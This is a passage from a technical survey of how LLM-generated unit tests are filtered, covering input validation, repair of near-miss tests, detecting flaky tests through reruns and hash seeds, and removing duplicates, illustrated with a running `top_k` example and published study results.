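Writing a validator by hand for every function would be slow, so *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which generates tests for programming contest problems, has GPT-4o write them. The model receives the problem statement and a correct solution, and returns a function that checks types, ranges and relations between the numbers. When the model later writes inputs, or programs that generate inputs, the prompt includes the validator as a guide. The system then runs the validator on each input and discards any that fail.

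Contest statements suit this method because they usually give exact limits, such as 1 ≤ n ≤ 100,000. Some conditions are less direct, as in a problem that gives pairs of numbers l and r and asks for two different numbers between l and r, one of which divides the other. The statement guarantees that a solution exists. The model is prompted to treat such guarantees as conditions to check, so its validator rejects any pair with r < 2l, which has no solution.

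Other conditions take too much computation to check, and the prompt lets the model skip them. In one example, a list of sums has to come from some ordering of the numbers 1 to n. Checking this would amount to solving the problem, so the validator checks only the size of n and the length of the list, and some invalid inputs can get through. A language model also writes the validator, so it can be too strict and reject valid inputs. He and colleagues got no valid inputs for 3.72% of the 32,500 problems they tried, which could be due to overly strict validators or faulty input generators.

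*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents TRAILS, a system that judges whether a program is correct when there are no trusted tests. It uses the code under test in place of a validator. A model reads the specification and lists kinds of behaviour to try, along with any conditions on the input, such as "n should be strictly positive". It then writes inputs for each kind, and the system runs the program on them. If an input crashes the program, the model gets the error message and corrects the input. If no input works within three attempts, the system drops that kind of behaviour.

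This is much simpler than a validator, but a crash isn't a reliable sign of a bad input. Neither version of `top_k` crashes on k = −1, so TRAILS would keep the input from test 10 unless the model had already ruled it out from the specification. And if a version of `top_k` wrongly crashed on an empty list, TRAILS might discard the input that exposes the bug. Tambon and Papadakis accept the loss of some valid inputs because their system has no simple way to tell a bad input from bad code. TRAILS makes up for part of this loss by declaring the program wrong if several kinds of behaviour in a row yield no usable input.

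### Discarding or repairing

All the checks so far discard a test that fails them, but a test that is wrong only in a detail can be worth fixing. *YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025), which predates their comparison of three models, calls such tests near misses. One of its examples is a Java class named `Pay`. To create a `Pay` object, a test has to supply two other objects whose code is elsewhere in the project. A model given only the code for `Pay` lacks the information to create them, and an error message alone may not help.

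Their tool, YATE, looks up the missing information. It first corrects the imports by searching the project, then collects the constructors of the classes the test uses and adds them to a new prompt. If the test calls a method that doesn't exist, YATE tells the model, and if the method exists but has different parameters, YATE supplies the signature. The table compares YATE with the plain method, whose repair loop does little more than send back error messages. Both ran GPT-4o-mini on the six Java projects from the later comparison.

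| | Plain, whole class per prompt | YATE, whole class per prompt | Plain, one method per prompt | YATE, one method per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 3,232 | 4,948 | 12,158 | 11,534 |
| Compiled | 88.6% | 94.6% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| Compiled and passed | 50.5% | 90.2% | 53.4% | 83.0% |

The compile rate rises by about six percentage points over a simpler kind of repair in both settings, so the gain over discarding every broken test would be larger. The pass rate rises much more, but a good part of that increase comes from a step unrelated to calling the right function. When an assertion fails, YATE replaces the expected value with the value the code returned. If the project contained the buggy `top_k`, YATE would turn test 9 into test 8, just as CoverUp's repair loop can.

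Repairing compilation errors doesn't carry this risk, as long as the expected value stays the same. Repair also seems to matter more than one would expect from the compile rates. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced YATE's compilation repair with the plain loop and kept the rest of the tool unchanged, line coverage fell from 61% to 48% and branch coverage from 51% to 32%. Perhaps the tests that fail to compile often have the most complicated setup and reach code that simpler tests don't.

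Repair would gain very little for a function like `top_k`, which needs no setup. Given the signature, a model would probably add the missing 1 to test 5, making it a copy of test 1. Test 4 would become `top_k(["a"], 1) == ["a"]`, which nearly any attempt at the function passes. Test 3 has no expected value, so the model would have to work one out, and both versions of the function return the correct one, `["a","b"]`. None of the three repaired tests would detect the tie-breaking bug, and generating a new reply would take about as much compute as the repairs.

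## Flaky tests and repeated execution

Test 6 from the list of candidates passes every check on syntax, function name and arguments.

```
(6)  assert list(set(top_k(["b","a"], 2))) == ["a","b"]
```

The test calls `top_k` correctly, puts the returned words in a set, turns the set back into a list, and compares the result with `["a","b"]`. Python sets have no fixed order, so the list can also come out as `["b","a"]`. If each run starts a new Python process, the test passes about half the time. The usual way to find such tests is to run each one several times on unchanged code and discard any that fail at least once. How well this works depends on how often a test fails and on what changes between runs.

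### What counts as flaky

*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* defines flakiness exactly. Run a test n times on the same code under the same conditions, and let r<sub>i</sub> be 1 if run i passes and 0 if it fails, crashes or times out. The test is flaky if

0 < r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub> < n,

which means that it passed at least once and did not pass at least once. The definition covers only the runs that somebody has observed, so a test that fails once in a thousand runs will usually look stable after thirty.

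A test with a wrong expected answer normally gives the same result every time. Test 8, which expects `["b"]` from `top_k(["b","a"], 1)`, fails on every run of the correct version. Test 10, which expects an empty list for k = −1, passes on every run of both versions. Rerunning a test therefore doesn't show whether its expected answer is right.

Some wrong tests are also flaky. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger describe a test that GPT-4o wrote for mimesis, a Python package that generates random personal data. The test draws a random blood type and checks that it is in a list of the eight valid types, but GPT-4o spelt O+ and O− in the list with a zero instead of the letter O. The test fails whenever it draws either of these types, which is about one run in four if all eight are equally likely.

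The function in this example is random by design, but its tests need not be flaky. With the right spelling, the test would pass every time because it checks a property of every allowed result. A test that expected the blood type to be A+ would be flaky even if the function worked correctly.

The code under test can also be at fault. Here is a third version of `top_k`, whose author forgot the alphabetical tie-break:

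```python
# no tie-break
def top_k(words, k):
    return sorted(set(words), key=lambda w: -words.count(w))[:k]
```

Tied words now come out in the order of the set. Test 9, which correctly expects `["a"]` from `top_k(["b","a"], 1)`, passes in about half of all fresh starts, just as test 6 does on the correct version. A filter that reruns the tests on this code would discard test 9 as flaky, although it detects a real bug. If a reference implementation gives the same answer every time, it is safer to rerun the tests on that, since any flakiness must then come from the tests.

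### How many runs are enough

Suppose a test fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. It passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so a filter that requires all n runs to pass catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The table gives this probability for five runs, the number TestGen-LLM uses, and for thirty. The last column shows how many runs it takes to catch the test with 99% probability.

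| Failure probability p | Caught by 5 runs | Caught by 30 runs | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 96% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 26% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 3% | 4,603 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.01 for n, which gives n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p). For p = 0.01 this is 458.2, so 459 runs are needed. When p is small, n is roughly 4.6/p.

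Running each test five times catches most tests that fail half the time but few that fail once in a hundred runs. These rare failures add up across a suite. If 100 such tests survive the filter, the probability that all of them pass in a given run of the suite is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the suite fails in about 63% of its runs even when the code is correct.

Berndt and colleagues cite a report from Google that flaky failures affect 3.5% of runs of its automated testing pipeline. To keep the rate that low in a suite of 100 equally flaky tests, each test could fail at most once in about 2,800 runs. A 99% chance of catching such a test would require running it about 13,000 times.

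A filter can stop at a test's first failure, so most of the running time goes to good tests, which have to complete all n runs. For a function like `top_k`, 459 runs take less than a minute, but that many runs are impractical for a database test that takes minutes. More runs also increase the chance that a sound test fails because of a temporary problem with the machine, such as a full disk. SAP, which develops the SAP HANA database, reruns tests about 30 times as a compromise between missing flaky tests and blaming tests for such problems.

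### Reruns that always agree

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which can be badly wrong for test 6. Python decides where to store a string in a set by computing a hash, a number that depends on the string and on a secret seed. According to the official documentation, *Command line and environment*, Python picks the seed at random when it starts, so a string's hash stays the same within a process (one running copy of Python) but is unpredictable from one process to the next. The randomness protects web servers from attackers who try to slow them down by sending many strings with the same hash.

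The seed affects the order of sets of strings, according to the manual for mod_wsgi, an Apache module that runs Python programs. The order also depends on the sequence of operations that built the set, as Steven D'Aprano pointed out in a Python discussion covered by the programming news site LWN. Test 6 builds its set the same way every time, so on a given version of Python only the seed can change the result.

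Five reruns of test 6 inside one process therefore all pass or all fail. The probability that all five pass is 1/2, whereas the formula gives 1/32. More generally, let P be the test's failure rate within one process, which may differ between processes, and let p be its average. The test passes all n runs in a single process with probability E[(1 − P)<sup>n</sup>], where E is the average over processes. This is never smaller than (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so shared conditions can make reruns less effective but never more effective. For test 6, P is 0 in half of all processes and 1 in the other half, so this probability is 1/2 however large n is.

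Common tools rerun tests in this way. CoverUp uses pytest-repeat, an add-on for pytest, to run each new test several times. With the option `--count=5`, pytest-repeat turns a test into five parametrised copies, which run in one process by default. Five runs would catch the blood-type test about 76% of the time, because each run draws a new random value. They would not catch test 6, because they all share the same hash seed. CoverUp can also isolate tests with `fork()`, a Unix system call that copies a running process, but the copy keeps the same hash seed.

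The solution is to start a new Python process for every run. The function `rerun` below does this and also chooses the hash seed itself, through the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`:

```python
import os, random, subprocess, sys

def run_once(code, test, seed):
    env = dict(os.environ, PYTHONHASHSEED=str(seed))
    try:
        done = subprocess.run(
            [sys.executable, "-c", code + "\n" + test],
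            env=env, capture_output=True, timeout=10)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return 0
    return int(done.returncode == 0)

def rerun(code, test, n):
    seeds = random.sample(range(1, 2**32), n)
    passes = sum(run_once(code, test, s) for s in seeds)
    if passes == n:
        return "keep"
    return "flaky" if passes else "fails every time"
```

Seven candidates passed the checks on syntax, name and arguments. With the correct version of `top_k` and n = 5, `rerun` keeps tests 1, 2, 7, 9 and 10 and reports that test 8 fails every time. It reports test 6 as flaky with probability 15/16. The test also has a 1/32 chance of passing all five runs and being kept, and a 1/32 chance of failing all five and looking like an ordinary wrong test. With ten runs, the chance of keeping test 6 falls to 1 in 1,024.

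If the program chooses the seeds and saves them, a developer can repeat a failing run exactly. Using the same seed for every run would hide the flakiness of test 6, because the test would give the same result each time. Python's `random` module has a separate seed, and setting it doesn't fix the order of sets. In *Random.seed does not affect string hash randomization leading to non-intuitive results*, a report to Python's developers, a user sets that seed, samples from a set of strings, and still gets a different answer on each run.

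### Test order and other conditions

A new process for each test hides another kind of flakiness, in which one test changes something that another test relies on. These two tests share a list:

```python
words = ["b", "a"]

def test_tie():
    assert top_k(words, 1) == ["a"]

def test_most_frequent():
    words.append("b")
    assert top_k(words, 1) == ["b"]
```

Both tests pass on the correct version if they run in the order shown. In the opposite order, `test_tie` fails because the list already contains a second "b". Running the file a hundred times in its normal order would never reveal this failure, and neither would running each test in its own process.

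Gruber, Scharnböck and colleagues (2024) studied search-based tools in *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* and found that the main kind of flakiness was dependence on test order. They generated tests with EvoSuite and Pynguin for 1,902 Java and 4,454 Python projects, then ran these and the developers' own tests 200 times each, 100 times in a fixed order and 100 times in random order. They spread the runs over at least five containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. They used EvoSuite both with and without its built-in mechanisms to suppress flakiness.

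| Tests | Number of tests | Flaky | Share of flaky tests that depend on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, by developers | 163,305 | 0.94% | 54% |
| Java, EvoSuite without suppression | 264,000 | 1.45% | 84% |
| Java, EvoSuite with suppression | 310,193 | 0.41% | 86% |
| Python, by developers | 303,711 | 0.63% | 90% |
| Python, Pynguin | 138,627 | 0.73% | 91% |

Generated tests were at least as likely to be flaky as developers' tests, though the difference is small for Python. Only 88 of Pynguin's 1,013 flaky tests gave inconsistent results when run in the same order, so a filter that reran the tests without shuffling them would have missed more than 90% of the flaky ones.

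Reruns in a new container and reruns in a used one also catch different faults. One Pynguin test expected an error saying that a file already existed. The file did not exist in a new container, so the test failed on its first run, which created the file, and passed on every later run. Berndt and colleagues found the reverse in MySQL, where some existing tests kept counts in variables that were never reset. Those tests passed on their first run in a process and failed on any repeat. A thorough filter therefore needs new processes, repeats within a process and shuffled order.

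Repeated runs on one machine can miss failures that depend on the machine. In *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran generated tests for 36 web services 100 times on each of two computers. For one service, an average of 11 out of 380 tests failed on the first computer and 173 on the second. Nearly all of the tests that failed on the second computer failed in all 100 runs there. They compared the text of error messages, which depended on the computer's language settings. These tests are not flaky by the strict definition, because the conditions had changed, but they are no more useful than flaky tests to a developer whose machine they fail on.

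Reruns also seem to miss many of the flaky tests that bother developers. Parry and Kapfhammer collected 75 code changes in which developers of 31 Python projects had repaired flaky tests, then reran the tests as they were before the repair. The reruns exposed the flakiness in only 40% of cases.

### What makes generated tests flaky

Gruber and colleagues also studied the causes of flakiness, excluding tests that depend on the order in which tests run. In a sample of 93 flaky Python tests written by developers, the most common causes were the network (28 tests) and randomness (16). Among 48 flaky tests generated by Pynguin, randomness was the most common cause (11), and 9 tests relied on an unspecified order or other unspecified behaviour. One Pynguin test compared a string that contained a frozenset, an unchangeable set whose order varies in the same way as in test 6. Pynguin reruns each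 test once to remove unstable assertions, but the rerun did not catch this one.

EvoSuite suppresses flakiness mainly by removing its causes. It replaces random number generators, the clock, the file system and the network with controlled substitutes, and resets shared variables between tests. This reduced the share of flaky tests from 1.45% to 0.41%, below the rate for developers' tests. But the mechanisms also caused some flakiness. Of 57 remaining flaky tests examined, 34 had causes that did not fit any known category. For example, EvoSuite's tests can check which class raised an error, and this can change when Java optimises the program at run time.

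The study by Berndt and colleagues is the closest counterpart for language models. They gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large more than 5,000 test files from four database systems and asked for additional tests. The tests for SAP HANA and MySQL were in C++, and those for SQLite and DuckDB were in SQL. They ran the existing and new tests 30 times in containers with fixed computing resources. The table shows what share of the existing tests, and of the generated tests that passed, were flaky.

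| Database | Existing tests | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

The generated tests were flaky more often in seven of the eight comparisons. The C++ figures are based on so few flaky tests that one or two more would change them substantially, particularly for MySQL. The SQL percentages look small partly because each test is counted once for every database configuration it runs on. Because each C++ test ran alone and the SQL tests always ran in their normal order, the study could detect little of the order dependence that was the main cause of flakiness in Gruber and colleagues' results. With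 30 runs, it was also likely to miss tests that rarely fail. The true rates are therefore probably higher.

Of the 115 flaky tests, 72 assumed an order that the database doesn't guarantee. All 72 were for DuckDB and closely resemble test 6. In one of them, the query combines two rows with a `UNION`, which removes duplicates and may return the remaining rows in any order. The test expected the rows in the order the query listed them, but the model had left out the `ORDER BY` clause that would have guaranteed this. Another 12 tests left something behind that affected later runs, 9 had problems with parallel threads, and 4 involved randomness. One of the random tests, which both models wrote, fills a table with 10,000 random numbers between −500 and 500 and expects a measure of their spread to be exactly 250. That is the right value for the distribution, but a random sample will rarely match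 it exactly.

These mistakes were systematic. Berndt and colleagues twice repeated the generation for the files with flaky DuckDB tests from GPT-4o, and 37 of the 42 flaky tests reappeared the first time and 40 the second. Generating the tests again is therefore unlikely to fix the mistakes, at least at temperature zero, which the study used. Berndt and colleagues suspect that the main cause is missing context, since the prompt contained only the test file and nothing about when DuckDB guarantees an order.

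Both models are now old, and a better one might well include `ORDER BY`. The rates are also weak evidence about small Python functions. A function like `top_k` uses no clock, network, threads or files, so almost the only things that could make its tests flaky are the order of a set, a random input or a shared variable. Tests for a function that reads the time or draws random numbers are more likely to be flaky, which is why Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger left mimesis out of their main benchmark.

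### Flakiness copied from the prompt

Models can also copy flakiness from the tests in the prompt. In Berndt and colleagues' study, nine of the 12 tests that left changed state behind were for a single SAP HANA file. The existing tests in that file were flaky because they called a function that raised a counter without resetting it, and both models called the same function in their new tests.

To measure this effect, the researchers ended every existing C++ test with an assertion that failed at random half the time, then asked the models for more tests as before. The assertion was unrelated to what the tests checked, so a model that understood the code would have had no reason to copy it.

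| | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| New SAP HANA tests with the random assertion | 1,939 of 2,794 (69%) | 2,012 of 2,591 (78%) |
| New MySQL tests with the random assertion | 331 of 792 (42%) | 507 of 867 (58%) |

Within a file, the models nearly always copied the assertion into all the new tests or into none. Two repetitions with GPT-4o gave almost the same percentages. Berndt and colleagues think the models copied more for SAP HANA because its code was unfamiliar to them, so they depended more on the examples. However, the comparison covers only two projects.

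The experiment is harsher than real use, because every example in the prompt had the same flaw, whereas less than 1% of the existing tests were flaky. A model that sees one bad test among twenty may ignore it. Still, the models' tendency to follow existing tests, which the engineers at Meta liked, clearly extends to copying their mistakes. Berndt and colleagues advise developers to repair flaky tests before using a test file as a prompt. Running the existing tests through the rerun filter is an easy way to find them.

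CoverUp's prompt tells the model to clean up after each test so that it doesn't affect others. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger found that this improved the tests but did not eliminate side effects. In one case, the model's test overwrote constants that the program needed and then deleted them to clean up. The test passed by itself but made other tests fail. By default, CoverUp isolates every test, which prevents these failures. It can also search for the test that causes them and disable it, which is better if developers will later run the suite without isolation.

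### Finding flakiness with fewer reruns

Changing the code under test can expose flakiness that ordinary reruns miss. In *Test Flimsiness*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of 28 Python projects 12,000 times each on the original code. They also ran each suite 12,000 times in total across 300 mutants of the project, which are copies with a small deliberate fault. A test counted as flaky if it both passed and failed on the same mutant. In repeated random samples of half the runs of each kind, the mutants exposed a median of 740 flaky tests and the original code 163, with 86 in common.

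Both methods used the same number of runs, so the mutants revealed more flaky tests per run. But two projects accounted for most of the gain, about 450 of the 740. Only 0.7% of mutants made a previously stable test flaky, and there was no significant effect in 13 of the 28 projects.

It is also unclear whether all of these tests should count as flaky. In one example, a test checks that a program lists workflows in alphabetical order. The mutant shortened some of the names before sorting, and names that became identical came out in whatever order the file system supplied. A mutation tool could similarly create ties in `top_k` by removing `w` from the sort key, which produces the version without a tie-break. Test 9 would then be flaky on the mutant, although there is nothing wrong with the test. Parry and colleagues do not claim that flakiness on mutants fully reflects natural flakiness. The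 method is better suited to picking tests for closer inspection than to discarding them automatically. Because tests can be flaky on mutants, a single run of a test on a mutant may also give an unreliable result.

A language model could in principle spot flaky tests by reading them, without rerunning them. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) tested this with three models on two common benchmarks. Even at temperature zero, the models' answers varied enough between repetitions to make them hard to use in practice. Models also can't recognise some flaky tests from the test code alone, for example when the cause is a side effect of a helper function defined elsewhere. Tools such as pytest-flakefighters, from the research project Test FLARE, instead use simple rules after a test fails to classify the failure as genuine or flaky, which can help with flaky tests that survive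 filtering.

For test 6, reading the code is enough. A few lines added to the syntax check could flag any test that converts a set to a list and compares the result with a fixed list. The obvious repair is to sort the words first:

```python
assert sorted(set(top_k(["b","a"], 2))) == ["a","b"]
```

This version passes on every run. But it also passes on the buggy `top_k` and on the version without a tie-break, because sorting the result discards the order that `top_k` is supposed to produce. If a model instead repairs test 6 by removing the set, leaving `top_k(["b","a"], 2) == ["a","b"]`, the test is stable and fails on the buggy version every time.

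## Duplicate tests and variety of invocations

Syntax checks and reruns evaluate each test separately, so they can't detect duplicates. Tests 1 and 2 from the list of candidates differ only in spacing and quotation marks, and both passed all of those checks. A filter for duplicates has to compare tests with each other, using a rule for when two tests count as the same.

### Five levels of sameness

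Two tests can match in their text, their syntax tree, their invocation, the lines they cover, or the mutants they kill. A test kills a mutant if it fails when run on that mutant.

| What matches | How a program checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | compare the characters | two exact copies of test 1 |
| Syntax tree | parse both tests and compare the trees | tests 1 and 2 |
| Invocation | compare the arguments passed to the function | tests 8 and 9 |
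| Lines covered | run both tests and record which lines execute | tests 1 and 9 |
| Mutants killed | run both tests on every mutant | test 1 and `assert top_k(["x","y","x"], 1) == ["x"]` |

The syntax tree leaves out spaces, comments and the choice of quotation marks, so tests 1 and 2 have the same tree. Running a code formatter on both tests and comparing the text has nearly the same effect, though some formatters don't change quotation marks. The first two functions below produce a key for the tree and a key for the invocation. Two tests match if their keys are equal.

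```python
def tree_key(test):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(test))

def invocation_key(test, name, signature):
    call = next(n for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(test))
                if isinstance(n, ast.Call)
                and getattr(n.func, "id", None) == name)
    args = [ast.unparse(a) for a in call.args]
    keywords = {k.arg: ast.unparse(k.value) for k in call.keywords}
    return str(signature.bind(*args, **keywords))
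```

Thanks to `bind`, `top_k(["a"], 1)` and `top_k(["a"], k=1)` get the same invocation key even though their trees differ.

Tests with the same text have the same tree, and tests with the same tree make the same invocation. Tests that make the same invocation cover the same lines of a deterministic function, but they may not kill the same mutants, because killing a mutant depends on the expected answer as well as the input. For example, `assert isinstance(top_k(["b","a"], 1), list)` makes the same call as test 9 but fails on far fewer faulty versions.

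### The same call with two different answers

Suppose nobody has a trusted version of `top_k`. The syntax checks and the input validator leave tests 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which make four different invocations. A filter that keeps the first test for each invocation would keep tests 1, 6, 7 and 8. It would discard test 9, which makes the same call as test 8 and correctly expects `["a"]`. Test 8 wrongly expects `["b"]`, so the suite would reject a correct version. Choosing at random between tests 8 and 9 would have the same result half the time.

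A deterministic function returns one value for each input, so no version of `top_k` can pass both tests, and at least one must be wrong. If the specification had said nothing about ties, both would be over-specified. A filter can detect this conflict without running any code.

A safer rule is to group the tests by invocation and drop repeats only where the expected answers agree. Where they differ, the filter can set the whole group aside until the correct answer is established by a person or from the specification or a reference implementation. It can also discard the group, but this may lose a good test. Agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that misreads the tie rule may write `["b"]` every time.

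*Automated Black-Box Testing* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose among three generated suites and prompts it to penalise contradictory expectations. The paper's alternative method merges the three suites and removes tests with matching syntax trees, so it would keep both test 8 and test 9, whose trees differ.

### How often models repeat themselves

Alshahwan and colleagues report that the tests from Meta's two models seemed to be either near-verbatim copies, often different in name only, or very different, with little in between. The duplicate filter could therefore simply compare test bodies. The observation is anecdotal, and the temperature of zero may have encouraged the copying. It also doesn't quite fit the first trial, in which one proposed change contained four tests with only superficial differences. The team solved that problem by measuring the coverage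 each test added, not just the coverage of the whole class.

Models can also copy tests from the prompt. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, a study of database systems, compared GPT-4o's new C++ tests with the existing tests in the same file by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one test into the other. The smallest distance for SAP HANA was 8, so there were no exact copies. For MySQL it was 0, so at least one test was an exact copy. The average distances were 299 edits for SAP HANA and 405 for MySQL, which suggests that wholesale copying was rare. But a quarter of the SAP HANA distances were 62 or less, and changing a test's name and a few of its values could take that many edits. The study didn't compare the new tests with one another.

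Tests with different text may still cover the same statements. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2023) evaluates tests that GPT-3.5 wrote for 25 JavaScript packages. In the median package, only 10.5% of the passing tests covered a statement that no other test covered. Deleting the other 89.5% could still reduce coverage, because two of those tests may be the only ones that reach a particular statement.

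Tests seem to become more repetitive as a model writes more of them. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, produce 20 tests for each problem in HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. The best quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the full suite's mutation score, the share of mutants killed. About 60% of the later assertions targeted code whose mutants the earlier tests had already killed. Some repeated an earlier assertion, and others tested the same branch with a trivially different input.

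Suites that don't come from a language model can be even more repetitive. He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the tests from suites for 500 programming contest problems and measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Precision fell by 0.63% for the official suites and by 5.94% for the suites they generated. They consider some redundancy acceptable because a suite of 39 tests takes about five seconds to run on average. Duplicates matter more when each test takes minutes or when a person has to read them all.

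### Repeats as votes

Removing duplicates can also discard information. CodeT ranks a model's solutions to a problem partly by how many generated tests they pass, so a test that appears ten times counts ten times. To count each test only once, Chen and colleagues formatted the code in a standard style and removed exact copies, then measured how often the top-ranked solution was correct. The solutions and tests came from code-cushman-001, and the percentages below are for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

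| Duplicates removed from | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 44.5% | 55.4% |
| the tests | 42.2% | 54.5% |
| the solutions | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| both | 42.7% | 54.7% |

Removing duplicate tests lowered both scores by only about four problems, out of 164 in one set and 427 in the other. When the system could submit ten solutions per problem instead of one, removing duplicates raised the scores by 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call the effect slight and inconsistent, and they kept the duplicates.

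One reason to expect a loss is that repeats can act as votes. If a model writes test 9 forty times and test 8 five times, the counts are some evidence that `["a"]` is the right answer. With one copy of each, the two answers look equally likely. The evidence is weaker than forty independent votes would be, since a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. A developer's suite needs only one copy of each test, but if a later step will rank solutions, the filter can store the number of repeats with the copy it keeps.

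### Getting more varied tests

The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature. Chen and colleagues used 0.8, and in their experiments with code-cushman-001, higher temperatures led CodeT to choose correct solutions more often. At Meta, the success rate did not rise consistently with temperature. When engineers could set the temperature themselves, 4% of attempts succeeded at zero, 5% at 0.4, 1% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.9. These figures are hard to compare because there were 30,483 attempts at zero and only 334 at 0.4, and each accepted test left less coverage for later attempts to add. CodeT can also tolerate some wrong tests among several hundred, whereas Meta's tool gains nothing from an unusual test that fails.

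Varying the prompt may increase variety more. In *EvoGPT*, Broide and Stern (2025) used five prompts for Java classes, each with its own temperature between 0.3 and 0.8. One requested standard unit tests, and the others stressed varied assertions, edge conditions, long chains of objects, or creativity. Running each prompt five times produced 25 suites per class. For one method in Gson, a library that converts Java objects to JSON, the edge-condition prompt led to a test on a plain string and the object-chain prompt to a test on a map. Broide and Stern credit the variety mainly to the prompts. This is plausible, but each prompt had a fixed temperature, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the temperature.

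They then improve the 25 suites by evolutionary search. Their genetic algorithm repeatedly picks two suites, favouring those that rank higher, and usually mixes them. One new suite gets about 80% of its tests from one parent and 20% from the other, and a second suite gets the reverse. The algorithm also alters some assertions, and the new suites replace their parents if they score at least as well on

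fitness = 0.3 B + 0.2 L + 0.5 M,

where B is branch coverage, L is line coverage and M is the mutation score, all for passing tests. On several open-source Java projects, coverage and mutation score were on average 10% higher than for EvoSuite and a language-model tool called TestART. The gain belongs to the whole system, which also repairs failing tests and asks the model to cover missed lines. Mixing suites only rearranges existing tests, so most new inputs still have to come from the model.

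Arnaudo and colleagues had three copies of a model each plan a solution to a HumanEval problem using a different reasoning strategy. One reasoned step by step, one alternated thoughts and actions, and one followed worked examples. Further model calls turned the plans into tests. The plans could be nearly identical in substance. In one example, all three find the decimal part of a number by truncating it to an integer and subtracting that integer from the number.

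With the best prompt, the merged suites covered 99.54% of lines, whether or not a filter had removed duplicates and malformed tests. A single suite covered 99.30% and used about a quarter as many tokens. Coverage was a bad measure of the benefit of using three strategies, because HumanEval's reference solutions average only six statements, according to Chen and colleagues, and almost any reasonable suite covers them. Mutation testing might have revealed a difference, but the study didn't use it.

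A prompt can also divide the possible inputs into partitions and request some from each. For `top_k`, the partitions could be lists with one clear winner, lists with ties, empty lists, and calls where k equals the number of distinct words. The kinds of behaviour that TRAILS lists from a specification are also partitions. To limit the cost, Tambon and Papadakis used three partitions with at most three inputs each, and within each partition their system drops inputs that run the same lines. Filtering each partition separately prevents one test from replacing all the others, as happened when a coverage filter ran on the whole list of candidates. But `top_k` has only one line, so the filter would keep only one input with ties. If that input were `(["a","b"], 1)`, the suite would miss the tie-breaking bug, just as the "abracadabra" example does.

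Zhu and colleagues instead train the model to avoid repetition. Their system, MIST-RL, generates tests one at a time and keeps a set H of the mutants killed so far. If a new test T passes on the original code, its reward depends mainly on

Δ(T) = Σ w<sub>m</sub>, summed over mutants m that T kills and that are not in H,

where the weight w<sub>m</sub> is larger for mutants in complex parts of the code. A passing test that kills nothing new receives a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. If the model wrote test 1 and then test 2, it would get a reward for test 1 and a penalty for test 2.

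On HumanEval+, MIST-RL's suites killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B's killed 45.5% with 7.6. Qwen3-14B, a larger model without MIST-RL's training, killed 58.7% with 5.1 tests. MIST-RL wrote more tests than Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks in the study, so its advantage over that model isn't all due to better tests.

### Different inputs with the same behaviour

Inputs can look varied without testing different behaviour. These three tests use different words and lists of different lengths:

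```python
assert top_k(["pear","fig","pear"], 1) == ["pear"]
assert top_k(["x","y","x"], 1) == ["x"]
assert top_k(["to","be","or","not","to"], 1) == ["to"]
```

In each list one word is more frequent than all the others, so the two versions of `top_k` return the same answer and all three tests pass on both. More tests like these would not detect the tie-breaking bug. The calls `top_k(["a","b"], 1)` and `top_k(["b","a"], 1)` contain the same characters in a different order, but only the second gives different results on the two versions. The number of edits between two tests is therefore a poor guide to whether both are worth keeping.

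Comparing tests by meaning has a similar weakness. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) describes LTM, a tool that uses a language model to turn each test into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. LTM measures how similar the embeddings are and uses a genetic algorithm to choose a subset of tests that fits a time limit. It doesn't need to analyse the code under test, which is useful for large systems. But the embeddings of `top_k(["a","b"], 1)` and `top_k(["b","a"], 1)` would probably be very close, so LTM might drop the one that exposes the bug. According to the survey, research on using language models to shrink test suites is still limited.

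### Choosing a small subset

Comparing which faults the tests detect is more reliable, but it requires faulty versions to run them on. Suppose the correct version of `top_k` is available, so the earlier filters have left tests 1, 2, 7 and 9. The table shows the results of running these tests on three faulty versions.

| Faulty version | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 7 | Test 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no minus sign, so the least frequent words come first | fails | fails | passes | passes |
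| no `[:k]`, so all distinct words come back | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| ties in order of first appearance (the buggy version) | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Tests 1 and 9 together detect all three faults. Test 2 adds nothing to test 1, and test 7 detects none of them.

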